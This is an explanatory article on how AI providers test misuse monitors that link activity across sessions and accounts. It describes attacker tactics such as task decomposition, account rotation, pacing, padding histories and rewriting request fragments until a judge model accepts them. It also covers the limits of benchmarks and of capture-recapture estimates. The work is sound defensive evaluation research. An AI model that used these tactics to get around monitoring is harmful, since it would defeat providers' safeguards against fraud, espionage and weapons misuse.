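# Testing misuse detection across sessions and accounts without real attackers

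## What is being tested, and why can't it be measured directly?

Companies that sell access to AI models, like OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude), forbid uses such as fraud, break-ins and weapons development. They enforce these rules through misuse detection, which uses software and human review to find violations in customers' activity. A standard monitor judges one request or conversation at a time. An attacker can exploit this by splitting a harmful request into pieces, sending each in a separate conversation or from a separate account, and combining the answers elsewhere. The threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model, includes users who combine permissible steps in this way across sessions, accounts, products and tools.

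Researchers and providers have built monitors that combine evidence from many conversations. Measuring how many attackers these monitors catch is hard because no provider has a complete list of the attackers in its own traffic.

### One recipe, six questions, three accounts

Suppose a provider forbids its model from reconstructing a bakery's secret recipe for spice cake. Someone who wants the recipe breaks the job into six questions, about the flour, the spices, the balance of sugar and fat, the raising agent, the baking time and the glaze. A home baker might ask any of them. Dividing a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable is *task splitting*, known as decomposition in research papers.

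The person asks about flour and spices in one conversation under account A, and about sugar and fat in a new conversation under that account a few days later. They ask about the raising agent and the baking time in a single conversation under account B, and about the glaze in another under account C. A *session* is one continuous conversation or agent run with its own context, so this example has four sessions. An agent is a model that carries out a task with tools, largely by itself. An *account* is the identity under which the provider records requests. It doesn't always correspond to one person, because people may hold many accounts or share one. A *campaign* is all of one attacker's activity towards one harmful goal, across every session and account.

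| Monitor | What it covers at once | Most of the six questions in one view |
|---|---|---|
| Request filter | A single request | 1 |
| Conversation monitor | One session | 2 |
| Account monitor | Every session of one account | 3 |
| Cross-account monitor | Requests from many accounts | 6, among everyone else's |

The request filter has no grounds for refusing the question about glaze, and a more sophisticated filter would not help. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that when attackers and honest users send the same request, blocking it may hurt an honest user and allowing it may give an attacker a necessary piece. The conversation monitor does little better, because two baking questions in a row look like an ordinary conversation about baking.

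An account monitor can combine evidence from several sessions. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes one design. Experts first list the components that a forbidden task requires. The system then turns each session into a row of 1s and 0s, with a 1 for every component the user obtained, and merges the rows so that a 1 from any session is kept. For account A, the rows 110000 and 001000 merge into 111000, or three of six components, which triggers an alarm set at half the components but not one set at two-thirds. The design is attractive because repeated questions and idle chat don't change the merged row.

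If the person had asked only two questions on each account, neither alarm would have gone off. This tactic is *account rotation*, which means moving activity between accounts so that no single account holds the whole record. Isak and Dressman exclude it by assuming that their attacker keeps to one user ID. *Pacing*, which has a similar effect, means spreading requests out over time so that few fall within a monitor's memory at once. A monitor that kept only the last week's activity would have dropped the request about flour before the one about glaze came in.

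Account monitors and cross-account monitors are both *cross-session monitors*, detectors that use information from earlier sessions when they judge a new request (the papers use the term "stateful"). Only a cross-account monitor can bring all six questions together, but it also collects many other requests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that converts each request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and groups it with similar material from all users. In the cake case, the group would fill up with questions from people who simply like cake. When a group contains enough suspicious content, a language model reads the most suspicious items together and decides whether they form an attack.

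So similarity of content is a weak basis for *linkage*, the inference that two sessions or accounts belong to the same actor. Better evidence usually comes from outside the text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing among the signs that connected about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three campaigns. Even these signs can lead a service to link strangers who share an office network, or to miss that several accounts belong to one careful person. Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish requests that a service can link to each other from requests whose answers reach the same actor.

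The innocent bakers also matter to the design of a test. A *matched benign request* is a legitimate request for the same capability that an attack request seeks, such as one from a customer who wants the same glaze for a birthday. *Background traffic* is all the ordinary requests among which testers hide a campaign. If it doesn't include matched benign requests, the test is too easy, because a monitor that flagged every mention of cake would get a perfect score against a background of tax questions.

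### From a record to a ban

A correct alarm does not stop misuse by itself. The provider has to record the requests, link those from the same actor, score them as a group, review them, act on the result, and keep that actor from returning.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes most of this chain. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation. Trained staff then review the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern over time. If they find an offence that merits a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to detect and stop the opening of new ones. Linkage is therefore used both before scoring and after a ban. If the reviewer in the cake case looks only at account A, finds three questions about baking and closes the file, the campaign continues even though the monitor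 was right to flag it.

The layers also work at different speeds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes model refusals and safety classifiers, with offline detection and threat disruption behind them. Offline detection may well identify the culprit only after the sixth answer has gone out. OpenAI also reports giving its monitors wider context for users it considers high-risk. That seems a sensible use of resources, but it makes detection depend partly on earlier detection. Account C has asked only one question, about glaze, so there is no reason to give the monitors wider context for it.

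The last step may be the hardest. The three campaigns Anthropic described came from AI laboratories that were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. They bought access through resellers with large pools of accounts, and whenever Anthropic banned one account, a new one replaced it.

A test of one step can't establish how often the whole chain works, because that also depends on whether the same campaigns cause the failures at every step. Suppose each of the six steps works for 90% of campaigns. If failures at different steps are independent, the whole chain works for 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of campaigns. If the same skilled attackers cause the failures at every step, the figure rises towards 90%, but those attackers get through every time.

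Most published tests cover only part of the chain. Isak and Dressman start from a known user ID, so their test skips the linking step. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) also assumes an identifier that stays stable across a user's sessions, and it discusses account rotation as a way around its monitor. The 2026 work on agent attacks, which has the same lead author, tests grouping and scoring together and ends at an automatic decision to allow or refuse. OpenAI states that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions). That figure covers only the model's own refusals, the first step in the chain. These measurements are useful, but none gives the probability that a provider stops a campaign.

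### What the scores count

*Campaign recall* is the share of test campaigns that a monitor detects, and it depends heavily on the rule for what counts as detection. In their 2026 tests, Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught if the monitor denies any harmful request in it. A monitor that answered five cake questions and denied the one about glaze would therefore count as having caught the campaign. Sun and colleagues instead count the attacker's successes, where success means receiving every piece the task requires. If the person then opened account D, asked about the glaze again and got an answer, the same campaign would be a detection under the first rule and a successful attack under the second.

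*Time to detection* records how far a campaign has gone, in steps or in time, when the monitor first flags it. Brown and colleagues count the attacker's turns before the first flagged harmful turn, so a campaign whose first harmful turn is denied scores zero. A campaign that the monitor misses scores its full length. This convention is reasonable, and leaving the misses out would be worse, but it gives little weight to misses on short campaigns. Missing the six-step cake campaign scores six, while catching a forty-step campaign halfway through scores about twenty. A monitor with poor recall can therefore have a good average time on a test set full of short campaigns, so average time and recall need to be reported together.

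The *false-positive rate* is the share of benign requests, conversations or accounts that a monitor flags or blocks. If a monitor flags 1% of benign conversations, and the errors fall at random, a customer who holds a hundred benign conversations has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The total number of false alarms also depends on the amount of benign traffic. In one setting with a hundred times as much benign as harmful activity, Brown and colleagues report 65.8% campaign recall with refusals in 1.47% of benign conversations. They give 272 harmful and 27,200 benign conversations as an example of that ratio, which would mean roughly 400 interrupted benign conversations. Harmful conversations are presumably much rarer than one in a hundred in real traffic, so there would be more false alarms for each catch.

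An overall rate can also conceal who bears the errors. Sun and colleagues write it as a weighted sum:

$$\beta_{all} = \pi_{cap} \cdot \text{MCD} + (1-\pi_{cap}) \cdot \text{BBR}$$

Here $\pi_{cap}$ is the share of benign requests that seek a capability some attack also needs, MCD is the rate at which the monitor blocks those matched requests, and BBR is the rate at which it blocks unrelated ones. Suppose that the matched requests are about cake and make up 1% of benign requests, and that the monitor blocks half of them along with 0.1% of everything else. The overall rate is 0.6%, which looks low even though half of the cake requests are blocked. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by setting separate limits of 1% for MCD and 0.5% for BBR.

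### The missing denominator

All these scores presuppose a test in which somebody knows which activity was an attack. In live traffic nobody does. If $D$ is the number of campaigns that a provider detected and $M$ the number it missed, then

$$\text{campaign recall} = \frac{D}{D+M}$$

and the provider knows only $D$. Suppose it found 40 campaigns last year. With 10 misses its recall was 80%; with 360 misses it was 10%. Its case files and its public reports would look the same either way. If it finds 60 this year, the monitor may have improved, or there may be more attackers. Public threat reports inherit the gap: Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for instance, presents case studies of operations that the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

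In live operation, a provider can learn fairly well how often it wrongly flags honest customers, but hardly at all how many attackers it misses. Nearly all accounts are benign, so it can estimate the false positive rate by reviewing the flagged accounts and dividing the number that turn out to be benign by the total number of accounts. This works less well for matched requests, because attackers make up a larger share of the people who make them, and the provider is still trying to find out which of those people are innocent.

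Having experts read a random sample of unflagged accounts would not solve this problem, for two reasons. First, the accounts they need to find may be very rare. If one account in a million takes part in a campaign, a review of 10,000 accounts will include 0.01 of them on average. More money could overcome this in principle, but not the second problem, which is that the accounts can look harmless individually. An expert who reads account C finds one question about glaze and marks the account benign, as any reader would. The evidence lies in the relation between accounts, and Sun and colleagues prove that for some campaigns the provider's logs don't contain it at all.

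The label "benign" is questionable for the same reason, since it often means only that nobody objected. In the 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues label prompts as safe if they derive from WMDP, an existing set of questions for studying misuse, because leading models almost never refuse those questions. "Safe" there means that models answer the source question. Isak and Dressman draw part of their test material from WildChat-1M, a public corpus of real ChatGPT conversations, where an unremarkable conversation could be one part of a harmful task that someone split up. The 2026 agent study takes its background from recorded coding-agent and web-chat activity, much of it from runs on public benchmark tasks. Benchmark runs have a much clearer purpose, but they probably resemble paying customers' work less closely.

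When accounts are labeled benign only because nobody flagged them, a test can give the better monitor a worse score. Suppose a new monitor correctly connects account C to accounts A and B. The old monitor never flagged C, so the provider's records list it as benign, and an evaluation against those records counts the new monitor's detection as a false positive.

Evaluators have no list of real attackers, so they use four substitutes. Three of them, simulated, red-team and seeded attacks, provide a known total from which to calculate a detection rate, but how closely these attacks resemble real ones is an open question.

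- Detected cases are campaigns that a provider has already found, which evaluators study or replay to learn what gave them away.
- Simulated campaigns are artificial attacks that researchers generate and mix into background traffic, and a set of them meant to represent the range of attackers a provider may face is a *simulated adversary population*.
- Red teams are people who attack the system at the invitation of its builders and change their approach as they learn how it responds.
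- *Seeded campaigns* are known test campaigns that a provider places in its live traffic to see whether the working detection system, human reviewers included, finds them.

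## What can detected cases tell an evaluator?

Of these four substitutes, only detected cases involve attackers who had real goals and didn't know anyone would study them. Providers publish some of these cases in threat reports, mainly to warn other companies and governments. An evaluator can read them to find out what first exposed a campaign, how the provider linked the sessions or accounts involved, and which facts are missing.

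### What gave the campaigns away

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The group relied on splitting each attack into pieces. Its software gave these to separate Claude agents and combined the results from multiple sessions.

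Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", which could have happened in several ways. A cross-session monitor may have added up the evidence, the agents may have exceeded a simple volume limit (at their peak they carried out several operations per second), or an analyst may have noticed one very long session. Anthropic at first saw only suspicious activity and recognised the espionage through later investigation. Over ten days it banned accounts as it found them. It doesn't give the number of accounts, the evidence that linked them, or the time between the first malicious request and the first alarm.

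Repetition was the telltale sign of the distillation campaigns, in which AI companies trained their own models on Claude's answers. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but Anthropic describes variations of one such request arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic doesn't say which signal it noticed first in any of the three campaigns it disclosed in February 2026. It reports that it caught MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, before MiniMax released the model it was training. But MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the roughly 16 million exchanges in the three campaigns, so even this detection may have come rather late.

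Anthropic discovered one of the biology cases in its September 2026 report through a single request. In May, a classifier, a program that sorts requests into allowed and forbidden ones, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, to be done at a military institute, could make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. The platform normally hid the content of its traffic from Anthropic, so the discovery seems to have depended partly on luck.

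OpenAI is even vaguer about how its account-cluster case began. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. Their operators promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" that claimed to be based in Israel. The case began as an investigation into AI-generated social media posts. Someone may have spotted the posts in public, or activity inside ChatGPT may have led OpenAI to them.

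In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned more Russian accounts, whose operators had mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors about their work. In KJZZ's radio news story *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Clemson University researcher Darren Linvill argues that using ChatGPT for these reports "helped get them caught". If he is right, the reports did more to expose the operators than their propaganda did, and OpenAI would have had much less to find from a team that wrote its own reports.

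### How investigators joined the accounts

The February post has the most detail on linkage. Shared payment methods and coordinated timing linked DeepSeek's accounts. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, used hundreds of accounts of different types, and Anthropic acknowledges that this variety made the coordination harder to detect. Anthropic attributed that campaign by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans.

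A monitor could check payment methods and timing every day, but a staff profile or a product plan helps only when investigators already suspect a particular company. If an evaluator counts links based on such profiles or plans as the monitor's detections, the monitor's results will include work that investigators did.

The September report covers campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, and its figures show how differently attackers can spread their traffic. The last column below gives the activity Anthropic reported per account per day.

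| Campaign | Activity | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million exchanges | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 exchanges | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 requests | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 requests | 5,380 | About 6 |

The figure for Zhipu assumes that all the exchanges came from those 273 accounts. An alarm set at 100 requests a day would go off for the average account in the first two campaigns but not in the other two. Many ordinary customers send more than six requests a day.

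Moonshot used fraudulent accounts to silently forward Claude questions from customers who believed they were using Kimi, and it kept at least some of the answers for training. Many of the people who wrote the requests were presumably unaware of this. An evaluator who labels every request from these accounts as an attack would penalise a monitor for not flagging an ordinary coding question. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so correctly linking two sessions to one of those accounts would not establish that they belonged to the same campaign.

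OpenAI doesn't say how many ChatGPT accounts were involved in the Burke Institute case or how it linked them. It does describe an overlap in their content. One operator wrote posts for a German-language Telegram channel, another made that channel's logo, and both promoted the institute. OpenAI may have linked the accounts through this overlap, or it may have used technical evidence and noticed the overlap afterwards. OpenAI also says it can't determine how the operators in Russia were related to the institute or to the people in Israel who may have represented it.

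OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) explains its standards of evidence more openly. It connects a cluster of ChatGPT users to a wider network on X because accounts in the network reposted the cluster's material and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. It also reports finding images that an earlier Chinese operation had shared, but considers this overlap insufficient to establish a connection. These distinctions are sensible, but they concern accounts on X. The accounts in the wider network don't appear to have posted any text from OpenAI's models, so even a perfect search of ChatGPT's logs would not have found them.

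A provider's logs are an incomplete record even of the AI work in a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different points in their work. The operators' own accounts of a campaign can't reliably fill the gap. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the Russian operators in the October case asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, whether or not they had been involved. An evaluator who used the operators' reports to decide which events belonged to the campaign would include some that the operators had nothing to do with.

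### Why published cases are unusual

Anthropic warns that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified. Choosing cases this way is reasonable for a public warning, but it makes them a poor sample of attackers.

Detected cases are filtered well before publication. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose these from a larger number of banned accounts because the records were detailed enough to classify the attackers' techniques. An attacker who rotates accounts leaves little detail in each, so this rule probably removed many of the attackers who matter most for cross-session monitoring. The study also found that 80% of the actors had misused Claude Code. This may be because attackers prefer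 coding agents, or because coding agents leave records detailed enough for an account to be included.

The same ambiguity affects trends. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of actors as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. They think attackers' behaviour changed, but accept that better detection may have contributed.

The published cases are also a small part of enforcement. Threat reports describe a few campaigns at a time, while OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week over distillation alone, according to *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), an article in the Spanish newspaper OKdiario.

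Testing only on detected cases can make a weak monitor look good. Suppose there are 100 campaigns, 50 conspicuous and 50 quiet, and the provider's current system catches 80% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the quiet ones. The provider then has 45 detected cases, 40 of them conspicuous. A new monitor that catches 95% of conspicuous campaigns and no quiet ones would detect 38 of those 45 cases, or 84%, but its recall on all 100 campaigns would be 47.5%.

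The reason for a ban can mislead an evaluator too. In two cases from the September report, researchers used Claude for work on toxins, and Anthropic's biology classifier let most of it through by design, because the work could equally have led to medicines. Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from countries where it doesn't offer the service. An evaluator who counted these bans as correct detections of dangerous biology would mistake enforcement of a location rule for the ability to recognize dangerous work on toxins.

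Anthropic also describes a more systematic search of 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions. The search found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Searching a fixed period and population produces something closer to a sample than a selection of remarkable cases does, because it also finds unremarkable ones. However, the search covered only activity that Anthropic had been able to associate with those institutions.

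### Replaying a past campaign

The most direct use of a detected case is *replay*. The evaluator takes the recorded requests of a past campaign, mixes them with background traffic from the same period, runs everything through a monitor in its original order, and notes when the first alarm occurs. At each step the monitor may use only information that existed at that time. Replay is possible only if the provider still has the logs.

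Replay tests whether a monitor would catch a known pattern if it came back, which does happen. Anthropic reports that the 2025 espionage group's method has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Researchers can also use reported incidents as templates for simulated attacks, as the FragBench benchmark does.

A single past case can also show that a detection method is unreliable, even if the case is unrepresentative. Guru and colleagues gave the espionage group their maximum risk score of 100, but the group had used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors and fewer than several low-risk ones. A monitor that looked for dangerous attackers by counting techniques would not have singled it out.

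A fair replay needs two rules. The first is to tune the monitor on earlier cases and test it on later ones. Anthropic uses what it learns from each case to strengthen its safeguards, so if its current system catches the 2025 espionage campaign, that mainly shows that the fixes made afterward work. This kind of check, which programmers call a regression test, is worth running, but a pass provides little evidence that the system would catch the next attacker.

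The evaluator should put all of a campaign's accounts in either the tuning set or the test set. If they were split between the two, a monitor could pass by recognising a repeated prompt or payment card. The distillation cases can be divided by date. DeepSeek and Moonshot appear in both the February and the September disclosures, and by September both were using a technique for recovering Claude's hidden reasoning that Anthropic had not described in February. An evaluator could tune a monitor on the older campaigns and test it on the newer ones. Even then, a pass might reflect the habits of two companies more than the general behaviour of distillers. A pass would also be harder to interpret if the monitor were built on a language model, because the model may have learned about the cases from the published reports during its training.

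The second rule is to remove signals that the investigation added. These include bans, reviewers' notes, labels that group accounts, and lists of suspicious addresses that investigators compiled. In the cake example, suppose investigators started from account A, found accounts B and C, and gave all three the same case number. If the case number stays in the data, a monitor can immediately flag C's single question about glaze, although nothing in the original traffic connected C to the others. A monitor could also identify attackers by the length of their records alone if the provider keeps full logs for suspects and deletes most of everyone else's.

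Even a carefully cleaned replay is informative only up to a new monitor's first intervention, because the recorded history after that point would not have happened. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool, so the requests from the second pool are partly a response to the ban. If a new monitor would have raised the alarm two weeks earlier, the recording can't show what Alibaba would have done then.

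Suppose a monitor catches nine of ten later cases under both rules, for a replay rate of 90%. All ten campaigns had already been caught by some other means, so the test includes only detected campaigns ($D$) and none of the missed ones ($M$).

### Estimating the campaigns nobody found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and later taking a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. This method, *capture-recapture*, can also estimate $M$ if the provider has a second source of detections, such as reports from journalists, victims and security companies.

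Suppose that in one year a monitor finds 60 campaigns, outside reports find 20, and 12 campaigns are on both lists. Then

$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{60 \times 20}{12} = 100, \qquad \text{estimated recall} = \frac{60}{100} = 60\%$$

The recall estimate is 12/20, the share of externally reported campaigns that the monitor also found. This calculation treats the outside reports as a random sample of all campaigns. Even if they were, 20 is a small sample, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 39% to 78%.

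The larger problem is that both channels tend to notice the same attackers. OpenAI describes a Chinese influence network whose fake social media accounts were easy to identify because they used stock photographs and default usernames. OpenAI banned the network's ChatGPT accounts, and the news site Philstar.com independently discovered part of the same network on X. A capture-recapture calculation would count this campaign in the overlap and raise the estimate of recall, even though two separate observers should be expected to find operators this clumsy.

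The following invented population produces the same three counts as before.

| Campaigns | Real total | Found by monitor | Found by outsiders | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 30 | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Quiet | 190 | 38 | 5 | 1 |
| All | 220 | 60 | 20 | 12 |

The formula again gives a total of 100 campaigns and a recall of 60%, but there are actually 220 campaigns, and the monitor found 27% of them. The formula overestimates recall because the outside reports came mostly from the conspicuous group, where the monitor does well.

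An evaluator who could correctly sort the campaigns into conspicuous and quiet ones could repeat the calculation for each group. This would give 22 × 15 / 11 = 30 conspicuous campaigns and 38 × 5 / 1 = 190 quiet ones, and both estimates would be correct. But the quiet estimate depends on a single shared case. With two shared cases it would fall to 95, and with none the formula would divide by zero.

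Contact between the channels also inflates the estimate. If a journalist's tip leads the provider to a campaign, the campaign will be on both lists even though the monitor didn't find it. Anthropic and OpenAI exchange information with other companies and with governments, so an evaluator needs to know who found each campaign first. Poor matching makes the monitor look worse than it is. A security company may describe some malware while the provider's file describes a group of accounts, and if nobody realises that both concern the same attacker, the overlap will be too small. The evaluator also has to exclude outside reports on attackers who never used the provider's models, because including them would lower the estimate too.

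None of these corrections can account for campaigns that neither channel could have found. The simple case had 100 campaigns. If there were 300 more whose operators asked one harmless-looking question per account and never did anything an outsider would notice, the monitor would still find 60 campaigns and outsiders would find 20, with 12 on both lists. The estimated recall would still be 60%, but the true recall would be 15%.

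## How are attacks spread over one user's sessions simulated?

Simulating campaigns removes the need to estimate how many went undetected. The simplest simulation has one user with several sessions under a single account. It is then certain that the sessions are linked, so the monitor only has to detect the attack they form together. Campaigns spread over many accounts need a different design.

### From a task to a labelled history

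A benchmark is a fixed test on which researchers can compare different monitors. To turn the spice-cake campaign into one, they would go through six steps:

1. Choose a task that the model refuses when someone asks for it directly, such as reconstructing the bakery's recipe.
2. Split the task into six questions and put them in separate sessions.
3. Send each question to a monitor by itself, and rewrite any that it blocks. If the question about glaze mentioned the bakery, an ordinary request filter could catch the campaign, and the test would not show whether a cross-session monitor adds anything.
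4. Combine the answers and bake the cake. If it comes out wrong, the history doesn't contain a working attack.
5. Add benign activity, both between the user's six questions and in the histories of other users, some of whom should be bakers.
6. Run the monitor over every history and compare its flags with the list of attacks.

Passing the check on the questions alone can make it harder to pass the check on the answers together, because a question vague enough to pass the monitor may be too vague to get a useful answer.

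Three benchmarks follow parts of this procedure. Brown and colleagues (2025) built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses from exam-style questions. Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) built *FragBench* from reports of real cyber incidents. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduced CSTM-Bench, which covers 26 hand-planned types of attack.

| | Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses | FragBench | CSTM-Bench |
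|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the task | Rewritten multiple-choice questions | Reports of 24 incidents | Plans for 26 attack types |
| Check on each part alone | None | A judge model must accept it | A judge model must accept it; succeeds for 12 attacks |
| Check on the parts together | Combined answer must be correct | Trial run with imitation targets | None beyond the plan |
| Benign activity | Pieces of questions that models answer | Invented session logs | Ordinary and hard scenarios |
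| What the score counts | Requests or users | Logged events | Whole scenarios |

### Questions that only a strong model can answer

Brown and colleagues wanted questions that a strong, well-guarded model would refuse, because nobody needs to split up a question that the model will answer directly. Leading models almost never refuse WMDP's questions, so these could serve only as a starting point for new ones. The new questions also had to be too hard for a weak model that anyone can download and strip of its safety training. An attacker who can get the answer from such a model has no reason to risk an account with a provider.

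The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite the WMDP questions into more dangerous ones, which gave 4,800 candidates. Three capable models agreed on the answers to 4,042 of them. The researchers treated these agreed answers as correct, which could let through errors that all three models share. Claude refused 1,227 of the 4,042. After the researchers removed questions that weak models could answer, only 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions remained.

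The benchmark measures the strong model's contribution to an attack as *uplift*:

$$\Delta = r_{attack} - r_{weak}$$

Here $r_{attack}$ is the share of questions the attacker gets right with the strong model's help, and $r_{weak}$ is the share the weak model gets right alone. In the simulated attack, a weak model splits a question, sends the pieces to the strong model and combines the replies. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly. The best jailbreak reached 18.7%, and attackers who split the questions reached 50.6%. If the weak model got 20% right by guessing, the uplift from splitting would be about 31 percentage points.

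Brown and colleagues also split the original WMDP questions, which the strong model was willing to answer, and accuracy fell. This control suggests the gain on the dangerous questions comes from getting around refusals, not from the extra reasoning steps.

Claude filtered the questions, so mainly models that behave like Claude refuse them. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.7% of them correctly when asked directly, so an attacker using that model would have much less reason to split them into pieces. The pieces also often looked suspicious. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%. Nobody rewrote the pieces until the models accepted them, so many of these simulated attackers would leave a record of repeated refusals. A monitor that only counted refusals might do well on this test and still miss an attacker who split tasks more carefully.

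The detection results use *AUC* (area under the curve), where the curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every alarm threshold. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen benign item. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Two monitors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of attackers at the false-alarm rate a provider can tolerate. Suppose monitor A ranks 95% of attackers above every benign user and the other 5% below every benign user, while monitor B ranks 5% of benign users above every attacker and the rest below every attacker. Both have an AUC of 0.95. If the provider can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of benign users, A catches 95% of attackers and B catches none.

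Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier, scored 0.60 on pieces of split tasks and 0.71 on jailbreaks when it judged requests one at a time. Training it on examples of the same attacks, which favours the defender, raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89, but split tasks remained harder to detect.

Brown and colleagues then tested monitors on simulated users with 10 to 400 requests each. A monitor that kept only recent requests worked when harmful ones were common, but enough harmless requests would push the evidence out of its memory. The researchers therefore kept up to 30 requests with the highest individual suspicion scores, however old, and had a language model read them together. With Llama-3-70B, AUC rose from 0.71 for classifying single requests to 0.86 for classifying users. With the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the memory seems to help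 little without a capable model to read it. Attackers who padded their histories with harmless requests could still raise the false-positive rate.

These simulated users aren't quite running campaigns, because the sampling rule sets how often a harmful user's requests are harmful but doesn't require those requests to be pieces of the same question. A history might contain parts of many forbidden questions but not every part of any one. The test therefore shows whether a monitor can recognise someone who keeps asking suspicious things, which is probably easier than noticing that six unremarkable questions combine into a forbidden one.

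### Real incidents, rewritten until a judge accepts them

FragBench comes closer to a full campaign. Mehta and colleagues wrote instructions for 24 incidents, most of them from the threat reports of companies such as Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Attackers' use of AI is well documented in 13 of the 24 incidents and unconfirmed in six. The goals are real, but the researchers had only public information, so they created an artificial split by having Claude Opus divide each job into 4 to 16 parts. They acknowledge that a real attacker would probably choose each part after seeing the previous answer, but fixed parts are easier to check.

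Each campaign has 100 versions that differ in details such as file names and addresses, making 25,400 parts in all. Each part runs in its own session and usually saves its result in a file that a later part opens. These files let the campaign work without a shared conversation, but a monitor can also follow them.

A judge model then read each part alone, and another model repeatedly rewrote the parts the judge rejected. This raised the share that passed from about 60% to nearly 100%. To find out whether the campaigns still worked, Mehta and colleagues ran the parts in a sandbox, an isolated environment with imitation targets. One model carried out the requests, and a second compared the results with the original goal. Some requests had become so mild that the model carrying them out did nothing, and the researchers fixed those by hand.

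The benign users have chains of sessions on matters like IT support and course preparation. To save money, the researchers had Claude write the logs of these sessions without running them, which may itself make them recognisable. Seven detectors learned to separate attacks from benign activity by reading logs of tool use. Their graph connects events that belong to the same session or mention the same file or address. The score is

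$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of attack events that the detector flags, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of attack events it misses. The seven detectors scored between 0.88 and 0.96, while the judge that read single requests was near chance.

Single-request monitors may still be useful against real attackers. The judge was near chance because the rewriting had removed the requests it could recognise. Before the rewriting, it accepted about 60% of the parts. If its decisions were independent, a ten-part campaign would have had a 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, chance of getting every part through. Its decisions within a campaign are probably correlated, so the real chance was higher, but the judge might well have stopped an attacker who couldn't test requests against it beforehand.

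The detectors had an easier task because nobody rewrote the attacks to evade them. They were trained on 70% of the samples and tested on the other 30%. No sample was divided between the two sets, but samples from the same campaign could appear in both, so a detector could train on dozens of versions of an incident and then be tested on another version. The test therefore mostly measures recognition of known campaigns, as does a replay that puts one campaign's accounts in both the training and test sets.

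The judge also read a request, while the detectors read logs of which tools the agent used afterwards, how much data it handled and which calls failed. Three of the five kinds of link in the graph connect events within one session. The comparison has no detector that reads the same logs one session at a time, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from combining sessions.

Natural traffic would also contain far fewer attacks, which would lower $F_1$. In FragBench, Mehta and colleagues scored their best detector on each campaign separately, always against all the benign events in the test. For a campaign with very few attack events, $F_1$ fell to 0.063 because the detector raised the same false alarms as for the other campaigns but had far fewer attack events to find. If it found nearly all of that campaign's events, it raised about 30 false alarms for each attack event it found.

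Scores for individual events also don't measure how many innocent users a provider would flag. The low-scoring campaign had an accuracy of 94.7% on a test made up almost entirely of benign events, which implies false alarms on about 5% of them. The proposed system scores a chain of events by its most suspicious event, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the chain, just as it grows with the number of conversations a customer has. If the errors were independent, a benign chain of 50 events would have a 92% chance of triggering an alarm.

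### Attacks that no single session reveals

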